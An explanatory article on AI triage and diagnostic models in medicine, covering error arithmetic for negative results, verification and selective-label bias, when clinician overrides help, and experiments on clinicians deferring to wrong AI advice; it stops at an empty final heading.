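# Medical triage and diagnostic models that override clinicians, and the right to be examined by a human

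## How triage and diagnostic models decide who is examined

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do most of it, using scoring systems that hospitals began to standardise in the late 1990s. Hospitals have since added statistical and machine-learning models that estimate, from a patient's data, how likely the patient is to have a disease, deteriorate or need a bed. Screening services use similar models to read images, and insurers use them to decide whether to pay for treatment a doctor has ordered. Most of these tools provide advice that a clinician is free to reject. In some services, though, the model's output sends a patient home or blocks a payment before any clinician has looked at the case, or overrides a clinician who has. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether a patient in that position may insist on seeing a human.

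### An emergency scale, step by step

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for an experienced triage nurse to answer in order. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, which means level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress, which means level 2. This level includes otherwise stable patients with chest pain that might be a heart attack. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the visit will use. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. All blood tests together count as one resource and an X-ray counts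 as another, so a twisted ankle that needs only an X-ray is level 4. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult's pulse is above 100, breathing rate is above 20 or blood oxygen is below 92%.

Nurses using this scale make many errors, and software should be compared against that baseline. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the assigned level with what each patient turned out to need in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. By the study's definitions, the level was wrong in 32.2% of visits. Most of these errors were over-triage, or rating a case as more urgent than it is. Under-triage, or rating it as less urgent, occurred in 3.3% of visits (176,131). Triage identified about 66% of critically ill patients. The comparison uses hindsight, and no nurse could have avoided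 all of these errors at the time. Black patients in the same data were under-triaged about 19% more often than White patients, as Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*.

### From data to a score, and from a score to an action

A risk score is a number computed from patient data to estimate the chance of a condition or outcome. The simplest are calculated by adding points. Hospitals across the National Health Service (NHS) in England use one of these, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff take six routine measurements and give each up to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. New confusion scores 3, so a newly confused patient on oxygen scores 5 even if every other measurement is normal.

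A score of 5 is a threshold, a point at which the service changes what it does. *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a one-page chart from the Royal College of Physicians, lists these changes. Patients who score 1 to 4 should be observed at least every four to six hours. At 5, observations should become hourly and the nurse must request an urgent assessment. At 7, monitoring should be continuous and a team with critical care skills should come to the patient. The College describes the score as an aid to clinical judgement and recommends that a clinician's concern should always override it where the clinician wants to escalate care. An override is a decision to act against a model's output, and this recommendation covers only overrides towards more care.

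Machine learning replaces the addition with a formula fitted to past patients. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. Some of the paper's authors work for the tool's maker. The software uses age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to compute the probabilities of critical illness, emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical illness or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the nurse's screen shows a recommended level of 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it shows 3, 4 or 5. The nurse may enter a different level. After the departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes.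 These figures do not measure whether the additional patients placed at levels 4 and 5 were less ill.

### Counting the errors

The usual measures of error are all calculated from one small table. The counts below come from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which tested software called IDx-DR. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye. Specialist readers determined the correct answers from better images.

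| | Software flagged | Software cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. A patient with a clear result will care more about the negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have the condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives it as 556 of 581, or 95.7%. This figure would change in a population where the disease was rarer or more common.

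That leaves 25 people with a wrong "all clear". Using a negative result to end or skip further investigation is called rule-out. If the result is wrong and the patient or clinician stops looking because of it, the patient has been given false reassurance.

When a model produces a score, lowering the threshold for flagging patients catches more who are sick but also flags more who are well. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) projected that AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits while raising 45 to 120 more false alarms, though they assumed the thresholds and illness rates behind this projection. Researchers often report the AUC instead, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Across four studies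 of adults, the pooled AUC was 0.874, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, a hospital cannot use it to determine how many patients the model will miss at the hospital's chosen threshold. Ashour and El-Banna therefore do not treat a high AUC as proof of better decisions or outcomes.

### Four ways a model displaces a clinician

In autonomous use, the output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. With IDx-DR, for example, a staff member at a primary care office, who has had four hours' training, photographs the patient's eyes, and the software returns a result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this result as a way of finding people who need a specialist, short of a final diagnosis. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*,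 which reports a later trial of the same product, calls it a medical diagnosis "made solely by the system". The first description is fair for patients the software flags, because an eye specialist examines them next. Patients it clears go home, and the software's decision stands until their next test, normally in 12 months.

An institution can also require its staff to follow a score. In *The Use of a Critical Illness Risk Assessment Tool*, Shah and Heathcote set out the steps for one English hospital, where a NEWS2 score of 7 or more requires review by a senior doctor and referral to a specialist response team. A nurse who thinks the patient looks well must still start this process. This rule leads to more examination, but a hospital could write a similar rule that led to less, for instance by reserving a scan for patients who score above a threshold.

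Clinicians who are free to overrule a model may still defer to it. For example, a nurse who would have entered triage level 2 may enter level 4 after seeing the model recommend it. This tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. Its extent is hard to judge from hospital records, because the entry is the same whether the nurse deferred or independently agreed. The physician Rajiva Gupta suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that experienced doctors may dismiss AI while younger ones accept it uncritically.

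The last way is to refuse payment for a treatment without changing the clinician's judgement. Under prior authorization, a payer must approve a treatment before it is given or paid for. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful narrowing of the spine. His doctors planned a procedure that included a steroid injection. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, refused the injection three times under a pilot scheme, and on the third refusal Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision. Private insurers face similar complaints, notably over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

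### Examination, review and signature

In a human examination, a clinician sees, questions or physically examines the patient, which produces information that is not yet in any file. The Emergency Nurses Association teaches that looking, listening and touching are the quickest way to judge whether a patient is stable. The effort of breathing, the quality of the pulse and the colour and moisture of the skin may be enough to recognise someone in immediate danger. Levin and colleagues list heart rate and temperature among the inputs to their triage software, but none of these signs. An examination can also reveal a problem nobody was looking for. According to the FDA's summary, IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, and in the trial the software did not flag 6 of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

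Human review means that a clinician checks the file, the image or the model's output without seeing the patient. A reviewer can catch a misread photograph or a mistyped number, but works from the same incomplete file as the model. Abràmoff and colleagues report that scans of the retina's layers showed swelling at its centre in 19 participants, while expert readers working from photographs alone recognised it in 6. Most of those participants needed another kind of test, because a second reading of the photograph would have helped them very little.

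When a clinician signs a result, the patient has someone to question and hold responsible if the decision goes wrong, but the signature does not prove that the clinician looked at anything. A manufacturer can also accept liability by contract, as IDx-DR's does, though *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as exceptional.

A single service may combine these forms of contact. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a skin cancer pathway in which patients left without any clinician's review if the software classed their lesions as benign, while a dermatologist assessed the high-risk cases remotely.

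Examination by a clinician is not necessarily the most accurate method. Abràmoff and colleagues, whose affiliations include the maker of IDx-DR, cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases of retinopathy that the reference standard identified. A diabetic patient who insists on an examination may therefore get a less sensitive test for retinopathy, though also a broader look at the eye.

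### From hand-scored rules to language models

Basu traces the principle behind modern triage to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, who treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. The physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed the Emergency Severity Index in 1998, and a study of seven emergency departments in 2003 had favorable results: 83% of patients in the most urgent category were admitted to hospital, against 4% in the least urgent. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians released its early warning score in 2012 to replace various local scores, and revised it in 2017. A nurse can work out the result of either system on paper and see which observation changed it.

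Machine learning finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict new cases. Its advantage, according to *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients*, is that it can detect nonlinear relationships. More than half of US emergency patients receive ESI level 3, according to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, which leaves many patients unranked relative to one another. Levin and others built a model called "e-triage" to divide this group further. Later, *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* compared the ESI levels assigned by OpenAI's GPT-4 with those assigned by medical experts. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported that a Microsoft system had diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist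 physicians, while choosing tests with lower estimated costs. Some patients now encounter AI before they see a clinician. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* notes that parts of the NHS already use it at first contact, and that little is known about how well it works.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory in this field is mostly arithmetic. Researchers can use a test's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of people who have the disease, to calculate how many of them the test will wrongly clear, but they cannot calculate what a nurse will do on seeing the result. They can predict that from experiments, in which they give clinicians the same case with good advice, bad advice or none, and attribute the difference in their answers to the advice. These experiments are less realistic than clinical practice. In a simulation like Microsoft's,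 somebody has prepared the case in advance, so there is no frightened patient who might forget to mention the main symptom.

There are too few field studies, which follow real patients in services that have adopted a model. *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026), a summary of an article led by Ahmad Guni of Imperial College London, reports that developers and regulators have judged most approved tools on technical accuracy, and that few have been evaluated prospectively once in use. Field studies that compare the months before and after a model's introduction have another weakness, because a change in staffing or patient mix can look like an effect of the software.

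Court files and official records can prove what an organisation did, sometimes in its managers' own words, but they usually come out of disputes or inspections, so they are a poor guide to how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Testimony has the same limit. Magnuson can describe three refusals and what he lost because of the delay, but he could not see how the scheme reached its decision or whether a clinician had signed it. Statutes and judgments determine what a patient can demand, though the patient may have trouble getting it at a reception desk. Whether the law should grant a right to human examination is an ethical question, because two people can accept every error rate in the literature and still disagree about what a hospital owes its patients.

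## What a reassuring result does and does not show

How far a patient can trust an "all clear" depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition. Prevalence varies between clinics.

### The arithmetic of a negative result

Call the prevalence p. Among everyone tested, the test wrongly clears a share equal to (1 − sensitivity) × p and rightly clears a share equal to specificity × (1 − p). Dividing the rightly cleared share by the total cleared gives the formula:

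negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) ÷ [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Skin cancer referrals are a realistic example. According to NICE, the institute that advises the NHS on treatments and tests, only 6% of urgent UK referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. NICE's guidance covers DERM, software that assesses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer's economic model uses an assumed specificity of 42%, and 95% is a plausible sensitivity, though measured values vary between studies.

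Out of 10,000 lesions, 600 are cancers. The software flags 570 of them and misses 30. It also clears 3,948 of the 9,400 other lesions, for a total of 3,978 discharges. The negative predictive value is 3,948 ÷ 3,978, or about 99.2%, which means that roughly one in 133 discharged lesions is a cancer.

If family doctors start referring more freely and the prevalence falls to 1%, the software misses 5 of 100 cancers and clears 4,158 of the other 9,900 lesions. The negative predictive value rises to about 99.9%, but the software is no better than before. A person with cancer still has a one in 20 chance of being wrongly discharged.

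A useless tool makes a good comparison. The one below discharges 42% of lesions at random, without looking at them.

| Per 10,000 lesions | Discharged | Cancers among them | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6% prevalence | 3,978 | 30 | 99.2% |
| Random discharge, 6% prevalence | 4,200 | 252 | 94.0% |
| Software, 1% prevalence | 4,163 | 5 | 99.9% |
| Random discharge, 1% prevalence | 4,200 | 42 | 99.0% |

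If 1% of patients have cancer and a hospital discharges 42% of all patients at random, on average 99% of those sent home will not have cancer, but 42% of the patients with cancer will have been sent home. A hospital told that a test has a 99% negative predictive value should therefore compare that figure with the one it would get without the test, which is the percentage of its patients who don't have the disease.

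Using odds is one way to separate the effect of the test from that of the population. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule that the odds of disease after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For a clear result, this ratio is the share of sick people cleared divided by the share of well people cleared. The software's ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.12, so at either prevalence a clear result cuts the odds of cancer to about an eighth of what they were. The random tool's ratio is 1, so its results don't change the odds. This method assumes that sensitivity stays the same in the new population, which may be untrue if the extra referrals bring in smaller and fainter cancers.

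### How low a risk is low enough

Whether a 0.75% risk of cancer justifies a discharge depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives the general rule, which can be applied to examinations. Suppose an unnecessary examination does 1 unit of harm, counting the appointment, the worry and perhaps a needless biopsy, and failing to examine someone who has cancer does r units. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected harm is p × r from discharge and 1 − p from examination. The two are equal when p = 1 ÷ (1 + r), and above that risk the clinician should examine.

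People rarely know their own r, so Nixon and colleagues start from the risk instead. In their example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Treatment makes sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly (0.94 ÷ 0.06). They judged that it was not that bad, and recommended waiting. For a lesion the software has cleared, the corresponding figure is about 132, so discharge is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 132 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment.

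A payer, a hospital and a patient could all accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether the patient should be examined. Suppose the payer sets r at 50, for a threshold of about 2%, because it pays for every examination and another insurer may be covering the patient by the time a missed cancer needs treatment. The hospital might set r at 100, for a threshold of about 1%, because it would face complaints and lawsuits over a missed cancer, but each unnecessary appointment delays another patient. NICE describes a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments. The patient might set r at 1,000, for a threshold of 0.1%, because an unnecessary examination takes an afternoon and a missed cancer could kill them. At a risk of 0.75%, the payer and the hospital would discharge the patient, but the patient would want to be examined.

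These values of r are invented, but there is some evidence that patients set low thresholds. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 87% of participants chose testing for a hypothetical cancer risk of 1%, and 89% did for a risk of 10%. A woman interviewed for *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms* wanted a test whether the risk was one per cent or five, because "my fear of getting cancer outweighs the percentage". But in *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, a survey of 3,013 people, respondents were more inclined to skip testing when their symptoms carried a risk of 1% or less. The researchers did not show them the risk figure, however, and waiting times and cost influenced their choices most.

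Some patients would set a higher threshold than their doctor. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) added a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In their equation, doubling that weight doubles the threshold. They concede that clinicians have made little use of threshold models, partly because the calculated thresholds have looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

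Software with a built-in threshold applies the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases to everyone. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies of screening mammograms, reports a pooled false-positive rate of 71.8% at a low cut-off score and 10.8% at a high one. The false-negative rate was 0.02% at the low cut-off and 0.12% at the high one. Someone has to decide how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth before either setting can be called correct.

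Language models contain similar choices in a less visible form. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. His doctor might weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a minimal gain in height, while the boy might want the treatment for the chance of growing 2 cm taller. The paper shows that a user can instruct GPT-4 to take the position of the doctor, the insurer or the parents on the same case. Isaac Kohane, one of the paper's authors, argues in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) that the human feedback used in training also affects whose values a system amplifies.

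### Misses that nobody counts

All of these calculations need a reliable count of missed cases, which is the hardest number to get. If the software wrongly flags a lesion, a dermatologist finds the mistake at the next appointment. But a patient whose cancer it missed may be diagnosed a year later at a different hospital, without anyone telling the service that discharged them.

The effect on published accuracy can be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 lesions at 6% prevalence, if the service traces a random third of the people it discharged, it will find about 10 of the 30 missed cancers and 1,316 of the 3,948 correct discharges. An analyst who uses only the patients with known outcomes will calculate a sensitivity of 570 ÷ 580, or 98.3%, instead of the true 95%, and a specificity of 19% instead of the true 42%. If the service traces nobody, sensitivity appears to be 100%. *Diagnostic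 Accuracy Studies in Radiology* lists this problem as partial verification bias.

The negative predictive value stays accurate, because the random third contains the same proportion of cancers as the whole group. The analyst could also recover the true sensitivity by multiplying the 10 missed cancers by three. This is a good argument for checking a random sample of discharged patients, but the sample has to be big. A sample of 100 patients would have almost an even chance of containing no cancers. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found the usual corrections unreliable when there are few false negatives. It gives the example of blood tests for prostate cancer, where men whose result is below the cut-off do not normally have a biopsy, so little is known about how many of them have the disease.

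Gaps of this kind are common in the evidence on AI. DERM's manufacturer gave data on 85,955 lesions to NICE, but only 27,747 had been assessed with a recent version and had final outcomes that could be used to calculate sensitivity. Only seven of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* had linked women with clear results to a cancer registry.

### What the model learned to predict

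Missing outcomes also affect how a model is built. Doctors can confirm whether a coronary artery is blocked only by passing a catheter to the heart, so hospitals have definite answers only for patients a doctor thought worth testing. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on such patients to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, who would need a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770.

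The researchers then ran the models on patients who had received neither a catheter nor a stress test, and looked for deaths and other major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance. Patients with lower scores tended to do worse, so a hospital that used the scores to rule patients out would have tended to send home those at higher risk.

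Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by how doctors choose whom to test. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal-looking ECG has the catheter test only if something else, such as the symptoms or a blood test, has alarmed the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG may therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained on these patients will give such an ECG a high score. Most people with a normal-looking ECG and no alarming symptoms are never tested, so the model has no data on them.

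The effect was clearest for unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG. When the researchers trained a model on that diagnosis, 34.3% of the untested patients in its lowest-scoring tenth had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in its highest-scoring tenth. A model trained on complete blockages, which are easier to see on an ECG, ranked untested patients in the right order, with an AUC of 0.709. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for missed diagnoses, and some of the fall in the AUC could come from measuring events instead of diagnoses. But the three original models also ranked patients backwards when the outcome was death alone.

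Training a model to predict a substitute outcome can distort its scores even if the records are complete. Suppose an insurer wants to find its sickest members and trains a model to predict next year's medical bills, because it has those for everyone. Two members have equally severe heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every month and costs $20,000 a year. The other lives three hours from a clinic and costs $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second member as lower risk, and more data will not help. Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a real algorithm trained on cost. Such a score gives falsely reassuring results to people who already have trouble getting care.

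### When an override helps

A clinician who overrules a model may correct errors like these or add new ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl framed this debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells Meehl's best-known example. Records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the records when predicting whether he will go.

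Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice a "broken leg", meaning a rare fact that the formula omits and that makes its prediction wrong. But he argued that they are also sometimes mistaken about this, so somebody should count how often they are right to depart from the formula. If clinicians do worse than the formula even when they feel surest, they should follow it.

Formulas have outperformed clinicians more often than the reverse. Recht reports two later reviews of studies that compared them. In the first, which covered 136 predictions, formulas were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of cases, clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. In the second, which covered 48 predictions, 52% favored formulas and 10% favored clinicians.

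Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from the rules of the comparison. The clinician and the formula receive the same machine-readable data, choose from a short list of outcomes and are judged on their average score. Patients with identical data must therefore get the same prediction, and under the usual scoring methods the best prediction is the proportion of them who have the outcome, which is the kind of quantity statistics is used to calculate. Recht adds that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that medical risk scores can remain in use for decades without revision. Meehl himself considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions and did not want to abolish them.

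When a clinician and a formula are compared on the same data, the comparison leaves out anything the clinician could learn only by seeing the patient, such as a broken leg. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tested how much this matters in 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. An adverse outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or discharge followed by readmission within 30 days.

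| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by the doctor | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

On average the simple score was competitive with the doctors, as Meehl would have expected. But at most levels of the score, patients whom doctors admitted were more likely to have an adverse outcome than patients with the same score whom they did not admit. The doctors were evidently using information that the score left out. Part of this pattern could be circular, since patients have to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues think the problem is small, because a separate specialist decided on the treatment and the data included readmissions.

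Adding the doctors' decisions to the statistical prediction did not significantly reduce its average error, so the researchers looked for policies that used doctors selectively. One policy sorted patients into seven groups, left the decision to doctors in only one group, and automated 86% of all decisions. It caught 97.4% of the patients with adverse outcomes, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and cut the share of other patients admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. That is roughly 14 fewer unnecessary admissions for each additional patient wrongly sent home, and whether that is worthwhile again depends on r.

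The skin lesion example shows what an override has to achieve. Suppose clinicians call back 400 of the 3,978 discharged patients. If they have only the information the software used, they may do no better than picking names at random, which would find about 3 of the 30 missed cancers. If they ask each patient whether the lesion has grown or bled, and the answers lead them to 15 of the cancers, the risk in the group they call back is 3.75%, five times the average for discharged patients. This assumes that clinicians act on what they learn and do not defer to the software. Researchers have tested that assumption in separate experiments.

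Overriding the software to give less care carries a different risk. The software flags 6,022 lesions, of which 570 are cancers. A clinician who dismissed 1,000 of these lesions at random would miss about 95 cancers, three times as many as the software missed.

### Why a second check may add little

Because software can miss cases, many services have a person check its discharges. If the software and the reviewer each miss 5% of cancers, both will miss only 0.25%, provided the reviewer is no more likely to miss a cancer that the software has missed than any other cancer. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this a strong assumption. If some cancers are hard for everybody to see, both will miss more than 0.25%.

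*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a second reader missed the same cancers as the first. Radiologists read mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI system had already read. When the first reader had found a cancer, the second missed it in 13 of 316 readings, or 4%. When the first reader had missed it, the second also missed it in 32 of 52, or 62%. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, so some of the shared misses may be due to the first reader's influence rather than to difficult images. The sample was also small, with 95 cancers read several times each.

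The table applies different amounts of overlap to the 30 cancers the skin software missed. The second row is based on an estimate by NICE's external assessors that review by a healthcare professional could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%.

| Share of the software's misses that the reviewer also misses | Cancers still missed, of 600 | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 1.5 | 99.75% |
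| 40% (implied by the NICE estimate) | 12 | 98% |
| 62% (as in the mammogram study) | 18 | 97% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 30 | 95% |

The reviewer and the software will probably share the most errors when both rely on the same photograph, because poor lighting or an awkward angle affects them both. A clinician who examines the patient does not depend on the photograph. Experts told NICE that a full-body assessment could also find additional lesions, but said that dermatology services currently lack the capacity for it.

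The order of the checks also matters. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that when a second test follows only a positive first test, a patient with a false negative on the first never gets the second. If dermatologists see only the lesions that the software flags, they cannot find any of the 30 cancers it missed, however skilled they are. They may also dismiss some of the 570 it found. If they wrongly dismissed 5% of those, the number of missed cancers would rise from 30 to nearly 60.

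## Experiments on clinicians who receive wrong advice

Clinicians who review a model's advice can correct it only by disagreeing with it. Researchers measure how often clinicians do this by giving them advice known to be wrong.

### The mammogram experiment

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

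| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong BI-RADS category can be too high or too low, so these figures do not show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop the bad advice caused.

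Comparison with an unaided group can substantially change how results are interpreted. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, physicians who diagnosed written cases with a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses were right 84.1% of the time when the list included the correct diagnosis and 30.7% of the time when it did not. Physicians who worked on the same two sets of cases without a list scored 72.7% and 38.6%. Most of the gap existed because the cases in which the computer missed the correct diagnosis were harder. In those cases, physicians with the list scored 8 percentage points lower than physicians without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

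Other experiments that measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI found clearer harm. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's output. When the AI was wrong, the share they diagnosed correctly fell by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations also reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

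People may defer to bad advice from any source. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all the advice, and inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate under either label. A patient who asks for a human second opinion may therefore get little protection if the doctor giving it has already seen the first answer.

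### Wrong "all clear" advice

Clinicians can be falsely reassured when software marks nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, 10 NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The drop is large, although the sample of readers was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

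Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, linked individual missed cancers to the model's advice. Eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies twice, at least two weeks apart, once unaided and once with a model that suggested a diagnosis for each slide, from normal tissue to invasive carcinoma. The pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings of slides with carcinoma. The model had also missed it in 19 of those 35 readings, which involved only six slides. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the cancer when reading the slide unaided.

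Despite these five misses, the pathologists missed fewer cancers overall with the model. Their sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% without it to 88.8% with it, which is about 19 fewer missed cancers over 312 readings. But a patient whose cancer was among the five would have been better off with an unaided pathologist.

Doctors who examine the patient themselves can also be swayed. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 20 medical students and doctors in Copenhagen scanned the same five patients, each with a thyroid lump. Participants classified the lump, ran software called S-Detect on their own image, then classified it again. The researchers derived a biopsy recommendation from each classification. Using the software changed the recommendation in 11 of 90 cases, from right to wrong in seven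 and from wrong to right in four. Students and novices accounted for 10 of the 11 changes.

Only one of the five patients had cancer, and S-Detect identified it as cancer in 15% of the scans. The software's overall accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. An examiner who captures a poor image can therefore get a wrong result from the software and then have to judge that result. With only one cancer, the experiment cannot establish how often S-Detect would lead a doctor to forgo a necessary biopsy.

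*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 21 clinicians and trainees read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For half of the decisions, they had software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a conclusion. Without the software, they were right in 66.7% of decisions. With it, they were right in 62.5% when the suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. But the 40.0% figure comes from only 10 decisions. Trainees made four of these and got them all wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of their six right.

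In one of these cases, the researchers meant to remove any mention of the diagnosis from the records but accidentally left in a sentence stating that a child called River had autism. The software suggested that River did not. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who did not see it. The numbers are tiny, but the other four who saw the suggestion either followed it or reached the same wrong answer themselves, even though the records stated the correct one.

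### False alarms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms from an AI influenced inexperienced readers most. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without the AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

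The French pathologists also corrected the model all three times it mistook a precancerous slide for carcinoma, including twice when it was highly confident. This may be because a false alarm gives the clinician something specific to check, whereas a missed cancer is not marked on the image. These experiments don't show that clinicians generally resist false alarms better than false reassurance, because the images, readers and software all differed between them.

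### Wrong advice from a language model

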